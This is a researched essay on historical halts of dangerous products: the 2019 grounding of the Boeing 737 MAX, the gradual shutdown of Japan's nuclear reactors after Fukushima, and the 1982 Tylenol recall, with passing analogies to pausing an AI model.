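Early on 13 March, Palazzo and Whitley (2019) described a global standoff in *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World*, with the United States and Canada still flying the plane. The evening before, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, had said that no other regulator had given him data that would justify a grounding, and the other regulators had in fact acted without such data.

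The FAA received the data on the morning of 13 March, when Boeing officials called Bahrami and showed the flight paths of the two crashed aircraft overlaid on a screen. The Ethiopian path came from satellite tracking data that analysts had just refined. Boeing also reported that a part found in the wreckage showed the flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS could operate. Bahrami recalled walking to Elwell's office and telling him they needed to ground the fleet.

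Canada had already grounded the plane that day because of the satellite data, joining about 40 other countries, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. Boeing recommended suspending the whole fleet, which it counted as 371 aircraft and the FAA counted as 387. The company said it still had full confidence in the aircraft, according to Air Transport World's *FAA grounds MAXs, cites new data and physical evidence*. President Trump announced the American grounding before his regulators did.

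People still disagree about whether FAA managers ignored their own experts. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the MAX during the investigation. One of them preliminarily estimated a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. An Associated Press story carried by NBC San Diego said top officials had overruled these engineers. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* disputes that reading. The FAA received raw flight data on 11 March but could not compare it properly with the Lion Air data, and some early information suggested that MCAS might not be involved.

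The two accounts are compatible. Engineers urged a grounding, managers chose to wait for better data, and nobody completed or formally reviewed the 25% estimate.

The regulators who acted on less evidence turned out to be right about the aircraft, but no MAX crashed during the two extra days the FAA took, so that delay caused no deaths. People died because regulators, including those who later acted fastest, let the MAX keep flying between November and March. The reasons China and Europe gave for grounding it both depended on there having been two crashes.

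### A global halt without a global authority

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty governing international civil aviation, recognizes each country's sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. The United Nations agency it created writes common standards but cannot ground an aircraft. Under Article 33, countries normally accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country applies rules at least as strict as the international minimum, so an airline can fly to many countries without a separate safety inspection for each one.

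An international flight therefore depends on several governments, any of which can stop it. The country where the aircraft is registered certifies it as airworthy, a government licenses the airline, and each country along the route admits the aircraft to its airspace. EASA issued two directives on 12 March. An emergency directive grounded aircraft under European oversight, and the *Safety Directive* (2019) barred foreign airlines from flying the MAX commercially into, within or out of the European Union. Britain turned back MAX flights already on their way, according to the law journal article *Rebuilding U.S. Aviation Leadership* (2019).

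The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), prohibited American airlines from flying the MAX and prohibited anyone from flying it in the United States. A statute already let the agency's head issue orders with immediate effect once he determined that there was an air safety emergency, so Elwell didn't need a court's permission. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

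Aircraft already in the air could land as planned but not take off again. The 2001 order was stricter, requiring pilots to land at the nearest airport. The FAA could allow test flights of design changes and flights without passengers to storage or repair bases. An airline that disobeyed could lose its licence to operate. The order would stay in force until the FAA decided that the emergency no longer required it, and it did not list any repairs.

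None of these orders covered the whole fleet, but each made the MAX less useful to the airlines still flying it, because an airline can't use an aircraft on an international route if the destination country won't let it land. The bans probably also put political pressure on the remaining regulators, who had to explain to the public why they still allowed an aircraft that Europe and China had banned. Panama's Copa Airlines stopped flying the MAX just before the United States grounded it.

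Regulators had usually coordinated both groundings and returns to service, led by the regulator in the manufacturer's home country, according to the Centre for Aviation's *Aviation safety regulators may diverge over Boeing 737 MAX's return*. The home regulator has examined the design most closely, and smaller authorities save a great deal of work by trusting it. In 2019, however, they were trusting a US regulator that had left much of the certification to Boeing. Regulators and industry officials told The Air Current that they feared losing a system based on trust, which had improved safety and cut the cost of regulation.

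### Returning to service

In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a fix to MCAS might take six weeks. The FAA did not lift its grounding order until 18 November 2020.

The grounding lasted as long as it did partly because people examining the aircraft kept finding other faults. In January 2020 the two flight control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with the new software, which had worked in simulators. In April Boeing announced two more software problems, one of which could cause a runaway stabiliser without MCAS being involved. The FAA also found that wires to the stabiliser's motor ran too close together. None of these faults had caused the crashes, but once the aircraft was on the ground, returning it to service with known faults would have been hard to justify.

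The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and does not operate if they disagree. It acts once per event instead of repeatedly, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists further requirements, including rerouted wiring, a test of the sensors and a readiness flight for each aircraft before it carried passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator. In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing was still proposing that they only read about the change.

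The testing may not have been fully independent. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The tests concerned the same assumption about reaction time that had proved wrong before.

The FAA replaced the general ban with requirements for individual aircraft. Its *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) ended the ban on MAX aircraft already registered in the United States only when a new airworthiness directive took effect. The directive required repairs before further flight, so airlines could not legally fly unrepaired aircraft in between. For foreign aircraft, the agency relied on the Chicago Convention, and its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) reserved the right to restrict aircraft whose own regulators did not require the same changes or equally safe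 ones.

Other countries took longer to let the MAX fly again. They had once promptly followed the FAA's guidance, but now they checked its work and added their own conditions, according to Reuters' *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX, FAA's global dominance fades*. EASA cleared the aircraft in late January 2021. China's regulator approved the changes in December 2021, but no Chinese airline carried passengers on a MAX until January 2023, almost four years after the grounding. Poor relations between Beijing and Washington may have lengthened the wait. Because each country can close its airspace to an aircraft and decide when to reopen it, the worldwide grounding took only three days, but the return to service took more than two years.

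### Who paid for the grounding

Boeing bore most of the direct cost. In 2020 it estimated its costs from the crisis at about $18.4 billion, according to *Software is infrastructure*. The total included compensation to airlines, halted production, legal settlements, and fixing and recertifying the software. It therefore covers the consequences of the crashes as well as the grounding, and Boeing would have had to pay for the repairs even without a grounding.

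In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. About $1.77 billion of this was compensation for airlines, much of which Boeing had already budgeted for. Another $500 million went to a fund for the families of those killed in the crashes.

Airlines lost money and later recovered some of it. Southwest, the largest American operator of the MAX, estimated that the grounding had reduced its 2019 operating income by $828 million. Airlines had a reasonably good fallback, since they could keep older aircraft in service, rent others or cancel some flights. American Airlines had only 24 MAX aircraft at the time of the Lion Air crash. After the pandemic sharply reduced air travel worldwide in March 2020, airlines had little use for the grounded aircraft.

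Suppliers could not switch so easily. Boeing kept building the MAX for most of 2019 and parked the finished aircraft, which protected its suppliers for a time. Boeing suspended production in January 2020, and Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the fuselage, announced 2,800 layoffs that month.

When the federal government closed US airspace in 2001, it compensated the airlines. It created no such scheme for the MAX grounding, which followed from a fault in Boeing's own product, and Boeing could afford to pay. If an AI model were halted, its developer might be in the position of Boeing or of the airlines in 2001, depending on whether people blamed the model or an outside threat.

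### Two shorter groundings

Two other groundings of Boeing aircraft ended much sooner. In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later another overheated on a flight in Japan, forcing an emergency landing. Two Japanese airlines stopped flying the 787, and the FAA grounded it in the United States the same day. Other regulators largely followed the FAA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Across the globe, a question of air safety becomes a question of American leadership* (2019).

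In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same type of panel. Investigators found that bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing.

| | 787, 2013 | 737 MAX, 2019 | 737 MAX 9, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths before the grounding | None | 346 | None |
| Aircraft affected | About 50 worldwide | 387 worldwide | 171 |
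| Fault | Batteries that could catch fire | Flight software that could override the pilots | Missing bolts |
| Condition for return | A redesigned battery in a steel enclosure | New software, rewiring and pilot training | An inspection of each aircraft, with any repairs |
| Time grounded in the United States | About three months | Twenty months | About three weeks |

The length of these groundings depended mostly on how hard it was to specify a repair. Inspectors could check a door plug's bolts by looking at them. The FAA approved an inspection procedure on 24 January 2024, and aircraft began carrying passengers again two days later. For MCAS, engineers had to show that new software would behave safely in combination with sensors, wiring and surprised pilots, and every test could reveal a new problem.

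The 787 grounding shows that a regulator can let an aircraft fly again without knowing exactly what went wrong. Investigators never established for certain why the battery cells had short-circuited. Boeing put more insulation between the cells, enclosed the battery in steel and vented any smoke outside the aircraft, so that a failing battery would not endanger the flight. The FAA accepted these changes in April 2013. This solution was possible because engineers could isolate the battery from the rest of the aircraft. They could not isolate MCAS in the same way, because it worked by moving part of the tail.

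The FAA grounded aircraft in 2013 after a battery burned and in 2024 after a hole opened in a fuselage, both times before anyone had died. These failures were hard to blame on the pilots, whom officials had partly blamed for the Lion Air crash. The FAA still doesn't ground a fleet on less dramatic evidence. After smoke from an engine entered MAX aircraft in two incidents in 2023, it left the type in service while it waited for a permanent fix. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports the inspector general's warning that the number of aircraft needing the fix was growing as Boeing built more. The number of aircraft needing a fix had also grown between the two MCAS crashes.

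When the FAA approved the inspections for the MAX 9 after the 2024 door-plug accident, it also refused to let Boeing increase production of any MAX until the company had improved its quality control (FAA, 2024). The restrictions lasted well beyond the three-week grounding. That December, the agency was still meeting Boeing weekly and issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024).

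## How all of Japan's nuclear reactors went offline after Fukushima

By May 2012, fourteen months after the Fukushima accident, none of Japan's 54 nuclear reactors was running. Most had stopped for inspections that the law required about every 13 months, and their owners then could not get the approvals they needed to restart them. Nobody ordered the whole fleet to shut down, whereas regulators grounded the 737 MAX by issuing orders.

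Japan's nuclear reactors went offline either at the time of the Fukushima accident or when they reached their maintenance outages, according to World Nuclear Association's *Japan*. The dates on which individual reactors stopped support this account. Writers often describe the shutdown as a single decision. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that changed how governments treated a technology, records that Japan "shuts down all of its nuclear reactors, and later reopens some." He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, an economic study of the aftermath, write that the government ordered urgent shutdowns in areas with a high earthquake risk and then gradually suspended the other reactors.

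### How the fleet stopped

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast. Eleven reactors shut down automatically when their sensors detected the shaking. A tsunami then flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut the power to its cooling systems, and three reactor cores melted.

Only 37 of Japan's 54 reactors were running on the day of the earthquake, according to an independent investigation cited in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019). About 26 of those kept running through the disaster.

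The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, lists every reactor in *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026). The table gives a stopping date for 19 reactors, all of which were still off at the start of 2026. Six had stopped before the earthquake of 11 March 2011, including three at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant that had been off since an earlier earthquake hit the plant in July 2007. Three stopped on the day of the 2011 earthquake. The remaining ten stopped on ten different days between April 2011 and May 2012, which is hard to reconcile with a national order.

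| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2011 | The earthquake trips 11 reactors, with 17 already off |
| 13 and 14 May 2011 | Chubu Electric stops two reactors at Hamaoka at the prime minister's request |
| 5 May 2012 | Tomari-3 stops for inspection, leaving no reactor running |
| July 2012 | Two reactors restart at Ohi |
| September 2013 | Both Ohi reactors stop for inspection, leaving none running again |
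| August 2015 | Sendai-1 restarts |

Japan therefore had no nuclear power for about two months in 2012, and then for almost two years from September 2013.

The Hamaoka plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, was the exception to the routine. Government seismologists had put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the area at 87% within 30 years. On 6 May 2011 the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked Chubu Electric to stop the plant until it had better protection against tsunamis. He acknowledged that he had no legal power to order the shutdown, but the company's board agreed to it three days later.

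Chubu could agree more easily than most utilities. Nuclear plants had supplied less than a tenth of its region's electricity, by He and Tanaka's figures, compared with about half in the Kansai region around Osaka. Refusing a prime minister's safety request two months after Fukushima would also have been hard to defend in public. The case shows that a government can sometimes get a halt without standing authority to order one, but this halt depended on a company that could manage without the plant.

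### How inspections turned into a shutdown

Before the accident, a reactor usually went back into service after an inspection of a few months. Utilities had safety agreements with the towns and prefectures around their plants, and by custom they sought local leaders' consent before restarting a reactor after a serious problem. After Fukushima, governors would not consent until the national government could show that the plants were safe.

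In June 2011 the industry minister declared that idle reactors were safe to restart, and in early July the town of Genkai, on the southern island of Kyushu, agreed to a restart at its plant. Days later Prime Minister Naoto Kan's government announced that reactors would first have to pass "stress tests" modelled on those in Europe. In these tests, operators calculated how large an earthquake or tsunami a plant could withstand before its fuel was damaged. Genkai's mayor then withdrew his consent.

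From then on, reactors shut down one by one for scheduled inspections, and none restarted. A governor or minister could keep an inspected reactor off just by withholding approval, while stopping a running one would have required a minister to find legal grounds and take responsibility for the consequences. AI models do not have to stop for periodic inspections, so a model stays in use when officials can't agree on what to do.

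The first reactors to restart were two at Ohi, in the Kansai region, which faced a severe power shortage in the summer of 2012. Both had passed the first stage of the stress tests. Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, approved their restart in June, after the local town and the governor had agreed, and despite large protests in Tokyo. The government then revised the region's electricity-saving target. Noda's decision shows that officials could restart reactors under the existing rules when they judged the shortage serious enough, so the shutdown continued elsewhere partly by choice.

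### New rules, local consent and the courts

At the time of the accident, the nuclear safety agency belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent body, replaced it in September 2012. The NRA's new safety standards took effect on 8 July 2013, and every reactor had to meet them before restarting. The NRA let the two Ohi reactors run until their next inspections in September 2013.

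An operator now needs approval for changes to the reactor's design, the construction work and its safety procedures. The NRA then inspects the reactor before and after start-up. Utilities applied for ten reactors on the day the standards took effect. The NRA approved the design changes at Sendai-1 after 14 months, and the reactor returned to commercial operation a year later. The NRA took more than 12 years to approve Tomari-3, whose owner had applied on the same day and now hopes to restart it in 2027. In November 2024 the NRA rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

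The standards also require a backup facility for controlling the reactor after a terrorist attack. Operators can restart a reactor before finishing this facility, but they must complete it within five years of the NRA approving their main construction plan. In 2019 the NRA decided that reactors would have to shut down if their operators missed this deadline. Sendai-1, the first reactor to restart under the new standards, shut down again for this reason in March 2020 and stayed off until its facility was ready that November.

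Local consent is still necessary in practice, although JAIF notes that it is not legally binding. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the governor of Niigata prefecture accepted the restart of two reactors in late 2025 after raising seven points with the national government. A year later, the government reported to him that work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters and that none of the improvements at 88 places on evacuation roads was finished (日本時事新聞, *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし*, 2026). By then, one of the reactors had been in commercial operation for seven months. The governor had accepted promises of better evacuation routes, and he had less leverage to make the government keep them once the reactor was running.

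Residents also took operators to court. Takahama-3 returned to commercial operation on 26 February 2016, but on 9 March the Otsu District Court issued an injunction against it, and the operator shut it down the next day. This was the first time a Japanese court had stopped a running reactor. The Osaka High Court overturned the injunction a year later. The Hiroshima High Court twice barred the Ikata-3 reactor from running, in December 2017 and January 2020, and later lifted both injunctions. In 2021 the Mito District Court barred the restart of Tokai-2 because local evacuation plans were inadequate, even though the NRA had approved the reactor.

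These injunctions stopped only a few reactors, and higher courts or later panels reversed several of them. But they made restarts less certain, because a judge could order a shutdown even after the operator had satisfied the regulator and the governor.

### What replaced the reactors

Before the accident, nuclear power supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* reports that planners had expected that share to reach at least 40% by 2017. Utilities replaced most of the lost nuclear output by burning imported fuel, often in old coal, gas and oil plants that had been idle. The share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% in four years.

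Japan had this spare capacity because it had kept old plants available, and the gradual shutdown gave utilities time to restart them. The only large planned blackouts came in March 2011, when Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, cut power to one district after another. It did so because the earthquake and tsunami had knocked out power stations, at a time when most of the fleet's inspections were still months away.

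The government ordered large electricity users in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions to cut their peak demand by 15% for the summer of 2011. It also asked households there to save electricity, but set no penalties for them. In 2012, as more reactors stopped, the government set saving targets for almost the whole country. The targets averaged 8.2% between 2011 and 2015.

The household campaign asked people to use fans instead of air conditioners, or to set air conditioners to 28°C, and to turn their refrigerators down from "high" to "medium". It even suggested the energy-saving setting on heated toilet seats, which would save only about 1% of a household's electricity. In one survey in the Tokyo area, 95% of people knew about the campaign and 71% said they had raised the temperature on their air conditioners. The average setting in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first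 summer.

He and Tanaka estimate that people and firms together saved about 84 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is roughly what Japan's restarted reactors generated in 2023. They calculate that higher prices explain only 10 to 30% of the summer saving, based on earlier studies which found that people reduce their electricity use only slightly when prices rise. Public appeals and the fear of blackouts probably caused most of the saving.

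### What the shutdown cost

The industry ministry estimated that replacing nuclear power cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014 (a little over $30 billion at the exchange rates of the time), or 0.65% of Japan's economic output. That figure depends heavily on fuel prices. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel for much of the period, partly because of instability in the Middle East, so the same shutdown would have cost less when fuel was cheap.

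Household electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region between January 2011 and December 2014, by 33% in Hokkaido and by 29% in Kansai. They also rose by 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. If prices elsewhere would have risen about as much as Okinawa's without the shutdown, the shutdown accounts for between half and two-thirds of the increase in the three hardest-hit regions. The breakdown by He and Tanaka suggests a slightly smaller share. They attribute 45% of the national increase to changes in the utilities' basic tariffs and the rest to imported fuel prices and a renewable energy surcharge, and they think the accident had little effect on either of the latter two.

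Burning more fossil fuel also raised Japan's greenhouse gas emissions, which peaked in 2013 at about 8% above their 2010 level. They would have risen further without the electricity saving, which avoided an estimated 43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 3.4% of national emissions.

### Deaths from dearer and scarcer electricity

Two groups of economists have estimated how many people died because they used less heating or cooling. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied the effect of electricity prices in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Regional utilities raised prices at different times and by different amounts, so the economists could compare cities where prices had just risen with cities where they had not.

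Neidell and colleagues found that a 10% price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3%, mostly in winter. Very cold weather raised the death rate, and raised it more where electricity was expensive, presumably because people heated their homes less. From this, they attribute 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities to higher prices between 2011 and 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be over 4,500.

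The study compares this with the toll of the accident. Researchers have projected about 130 eventual deaths from radiation, and by March 2015 officials had linked 1,232 deaths to the evacuation. An earlier version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), said in its abstract that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The revised abstract omits this claim, but the comparison remains in the text.

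The comparison relies on extrapolating from the cities to the whole country, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities alone are slightly fewer than the accident's 1,362. The estimate also counts deaths from the whole price rise, though the figures for Okinawa suggest that much of the rise had other causes. If the shutdown caused half of the rise, it would account for about 2,250 deaths nationally, still more than the accident's toll.

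Guojun He and Takanori Tanaka estimated a much larger number by studying the electricity-saving campaigns. They used monthly deaths from 2008 to 2015 in 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures, leaving out the three that the disaster had damaged most. They tested whether extreme temperatures killed more people where the government had set higher electricity-saving targets.

One extra day with an average temperature above 30°C added 0.09 deaths per 100,000 people when there was no electricity-saving target, and 0.25 under the average target of 8.2%. Ambulance calls for heatstroke on such days rose by about half. The campaigns had no clear effect on deaths among people under 65, but the economists estimate that they caused about 7,710 premature deaths a year among older people, or 0.7% of all deaths in Japan. Around 60% of these premature deaths occurred in summer.

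The two studies disagree about summer. Neidell and colleagues found no significant effect of prices on deaths in the heat, most likely because they isolated the effect of prices, while the campaigns got people to turn off their air conditioners even where prices had hardly changed. The two totals should not be added, because He and Tanaka's figure already includes the effect of higher prices along with that of the campaigns.

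The figure of 7,710 is a rough estimate. It assumes a given saving target had the same effect everywhere and in every year, and less than 1% of the days studied were above 30°C. Some of the shortage would have happened without the shutdown, particularly around Tokyo, where the tsunami had destroyed power stations. The estimate also leaves out any deaths the campaigns prevented by avoiding blackouts. Still, the heatstroke figures fit the explanation, and the economists found no sign that worse medical care or air pollution was responsible.

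The government might have avoided some of these deaths while keeping the reactors off. It exempted hospitals from many of the electricity-saving measures, but most older people spent hot days at home, where the general advice was to use less air conditioning. Much larger electricity price increases for industry, or a campaign telling older people to ignore that advice, could have shifted the saving to people at less risk.

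### What the shutdown may have prevented

Neither study puts a value on the accidents that the shutdown might have prevented, but Japan's operating record allows a rough estimate. By 2011 the country's reactors had run for a combined total of about 1,500 years, with one accident on the scale of Fukushima. At that rate, keeping 40 reactors off for four years would prevent about a tenth of an accident on average, or some 150 deaths if another accident were as deadly as Fukushima. Even if the true risk was ten times higher, the shutdown would have prevented about 1,500 deaths, fewer than either study attributes to the loss of electricity.

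But deaths were only part of the harm at Fukushima. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and the clean-up will take decades. The accident could also have been much worse. In March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst-case scenario for Kan in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have had to leave. Someone who thinks this was a real possibility could reasonably accept large losses to avoid it.

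In 2011 officials had good reason to distrust the old safety assessments. The same regulator had approved every plant, and nobody knew how many others faced a tsunami risk higher than assessed. The case for a halt was strongest in the first year or two, before operators had built higher sea walls and installed more backup power. It weakened as reactors with these improvements waited years for approval.

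Switching reactors off didn't remove all the danger, because their used fuel still needed cooling. One of the worst fears at Fukushima was about the fuel pool at reactor 4, which was already shut down for inspection when the earthquake struck.

### Fifteen years later

Fifteen reactors have restarted under the new standards. The first twelve were all pressurised water reactors. The first boiling water reactor, the type used at Fukushima, restarted in late 2024. The remaining 39 of the original 54 reactors are closed for good or still waiting to restart.

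| Position in autumn 2026 | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Restarted | 15 |
| Approved by the NRA but not restarted | 3 |
| Under NRA review | 4 |
| Rejected, or application withdrawn | 3 |
| No application made | 8 |
| Permanently closed at the two Fukushima plants | 10 |
| Permanently closed elsewhere | 11 |

The 15 restarted reactors don't all run at once, because they still have to stop for inspections. At least three were off on 7 August 2026, according to JAIF's table. Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection* reports that Genkai-3 restarted on 27 October and that neighbouring Genkai-4 was due to stop in mid-November.

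Japan's nuclear output reached 101 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026). Nuclear power now supplies about a tenth of the country's electricity, a third of its share before the accident. The government wants it to supply around 20% by 2040. It has dropped its commitment to depend on nuclear power as little as possible, and a law in force since June 2025 lets operators exclude time offline from a reactor's maximum operating life.

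TEPCO owns the seven-reactor Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, one of the world's largest nuclear plants. The NRA approved design changes for two of the reactors in December 2017, but in 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the plant after finding serious security failures. It lifted the ban only at the end of 2023. Reactor 6 restarted in January 2026 after 13 years and 10 months offline, but soon stopped again. It restarted on 9 February, then stopped for repairs to its generating equipment before entering commercial operation on 16 April. Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that by June the reactor was supplying electricity during a global oil crisis. However, the plant's pools for used fuel will be full within about five years.

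TEPCO had planned to restart reactor 7 by 2030, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026). Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company announced a further delay of more than a year because construction of its anti-terrorism facility was behind schedule.

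Hamaoka has never restarted, although Kan had asked for a halt only until the plant was better protected against tsunamis. In January 2026 the NRA paused its review of two reactors there after Chubu Electric admitted falsifying data about earthquake resistance, according to the Renewable Energy Institute's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)* (2026). In July the NRA announced that the company had tried to hide data after the investigation began. Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations in September, and the company withdrew its application to restart the reactors, as Nippon.com reports in *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

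## The Tylenol withdrawal of 1982

In October 1982 Johnson & Johnson withdrew about 31 million bottles of Tylenol capsules from the American market, after seven people around Chicago died from capsules that someone had filled with cyanide. Like Chubu Electric at Hamaoka, the company acted without a legal order. But it decided on the nationwide withdrawal five days after the first public warning, and by then shops and local officials had removed Tylenol from many shelves.

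Tylenol was the best-selling painkiller in the United States. Each capsule was a gelatin shell full of powder, and anyone could pull the shell apart, refill it and close it again. The bottles had no seal, only cotton under the cap.

### From one lot to the whole country

On the evening of 29 September, public health nurse Helen Jensen found that six capsules were missing from a Tylenol bottle in a house where three people had collapsed. She suspected the capsules, but nobody at the hospital believed her at first. Then an investigator noticed that this bottle and one from another victim's home had the same lot number, MC2880, and that both smelled of almonds, a sign of cyanide.

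The medical examiner's office for Cook County, which includes Chicago, decided to warn the public the next morning. Roy Dames, who ran the office, told Chicago magazine that he informed a company executive, probably its chief, who replied, "Do you have to?" Dames asked whether he had a better idea, and the executive did not.

| Date in 1982 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September, 10 a.m. | Medical examiner's office | Warned people not to take Tylenol |
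| 30 September | Jewel and Walgreens | Stopped selling Extra-Strength Tylenol in their Midwestern shops |
| 30 September, 3 p.m. | Johnson & Johnson | Recalled lot MC2880 |
| 1 October | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Advised consumers to avoid the capsules |
| 1 October, 11 p.m. | Mayor Jane Byrne | Announced the removal of all Tylenol from Chicago's shops |
| 4 October | Chicago City Council | Required tamper-resistant packaging for drugs sold in shops |
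| 5 October | Johnson & Johnson | Recalled all Tylenol capsules nationwide |

Some local officials weren't sure they had the power to act. When Jensen asked the police in Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb, to get Tylenol off the shelves, they said they couldn't, but the deputy chief then told her to go ahead. Byrne later said she didn't think she had done anything like it before. A reporter who covered the story recalls in the Daily Herald's *The stories that stick with us* that state health officials also ordered all Tylenol out of the shops.

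All seven victims took their capsules on 29 September, before anyone issued a warning, so the halts could only protect other people. Investigators found about 50 poisoned capsules in eight bottles, all from the Chicago area. Since Chicago's shops had stopped selling Tylenol by the weekend, the local measures probably prevented more cyanide deaths than the national recall did.

### What the company chose

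The first recall covered 93,400 bottles, according to the 1982 news report *Three Die After Taking Cyanide-Tainted Tylenol*. That was a reasonable response on Thursday, when a contaminated batch was still a possible explanation. Time's *Poison Madness in the Midwest* reported that the company also sent half a million warning messages to doctors, hospitals and distributors, and had recalled three lots by the weekend.

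Early on Friday the company learned that a sixth victim's capsules had come from its other plant, in Texas. Poisoning at both plants was almost impossible, so someone must have tampered with the bottles around Chicago. This cleared the factories but also made lot numbers a poor guide to which bottles were safe, because the poisoner could have opened any bottle on a shelf. David Collins, the executive in charge of the response, admitted that at the time he thought only that he now had two lots to recall.

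Johnson & Johnson's chairman, James Burke, went to Washington on Monday and argued for recalling all Extra-Strength capsules. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) reports that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the FDA both advised him against acting hastily. The FBI feared the poisoner would conclude, "I can bring a major corporation to its knees." The FDA thought a recall might cause more anxiety than it relieved. On Tuesday, after news of a strychnine poisoning in California that also involved Tylenol capsules, the FDA agreed to the recall.

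Moore based this account on interviews with Burke and his colleagues a few weeks later, so it is the company's version. Ferpi's *Fortune lauds Tylenol PR* (2007) contains a less flattering but compatible version, in which the crisis consultant James Lukaszewski describes an enormous debate inside the company that began only on Monday. Burke himself said it was hard to convince managers at McNeil, the subsidiary that made Tylenol, that the cost didn't matter.

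Accounts also disagree on what the company recalled. Chicago magazine and HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) say it recalled all Tylenol products. Moore's more detailed account says it recalled only capsules, which made up 35 to 40% of the Tylenol line. Moore's version is almost certainly right, because the company was offering to exchange capsules for tablets.

Business schools have taught the case as a model for decades. Knowledge at Wharton's *Tylenol and the Legacy of J&J's James Burke* calls Burke's actions a legendary example of good crisis management. A later Time article credits the company with quickly recalling all its products and putting customers' safety above profit. Lukaszewski calls the usual story a "fairy tale" and says his students generally believe the company pulled the drug within one to three days.

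The critics are right about the timing, but Burke still deserves some credit. He recalled more than 300 times as many bottles as the first lot contained, and he had wanted to do so when two federal agencies were telling him to wait.

### Nobody could have ordered the recall

The FDA had no power to order a drug recall in 1982. *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products* (Burrows, 2010) lists the products whose recall it could order 28 years later as infant formula, medical devices, human tissue products and tobacco. For drugs, the agency could only request a recall. If a company refused, the FDA could seize the goods or go to court. The agency acknowledges in its regulations that a recall generally protects consumers better than seizure when a company has distributed many lots widely, as was the case with Tylenol.

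The agency could still warn people, and its advice on 1 October to avoid the capsules probably had some of the effect of a ban. Time magazine called even that advice belated.

Congress has been slow to give the FDA the power to order drug recalls. Industry lobbyists blocked an attempt in 2012, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Would Get Mandatory Recall Authority For Drugs*. In 2018, during the opioid crisis, Congress granted the power for controlled substances only, Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown* reports. The Tylenol recall may have helped the lobbyists' case, because it seemed to show that companies would withdraw a dangerous drug without an order.

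### Why the company could afford to stop

Only one company made Tylenol, and it had records of where every lot had gone. It could not disable bottles in people's homes, but it didn't need to, because people who knew about the poisonings had good reason not to open their bottles. In the company's surveys, 94% of consumers knew that Tylenol was involved.

People in pain could take other painkillers. Any drug company could make acetaminophen, Tylenol's active ingredient, and Johnson & Johnson still sold its own tablets. Sales of other painkillers rose by 10% in the week after the deaths, according to the Oregon Daily Emerald's *Tylenol scare causes run on other products* (1982). Aspirin-free products ran short in many shops because Tylenol had supplied about a third of the market. One rival responded by running its acetaminophen plants around the clock.

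The recall cost about $100 million before taxes, mostly for buying bottles back and shipping them to disposal points. Tylenol brought in an estimated 7% of Johnson & Johnson's $5.4 billion in annual sales and 15 to 20% of its profits, so the loss was significant but did not threaten the company's survival. Burke said the decisions would have been much harder if Tylenol had been a separate firm.

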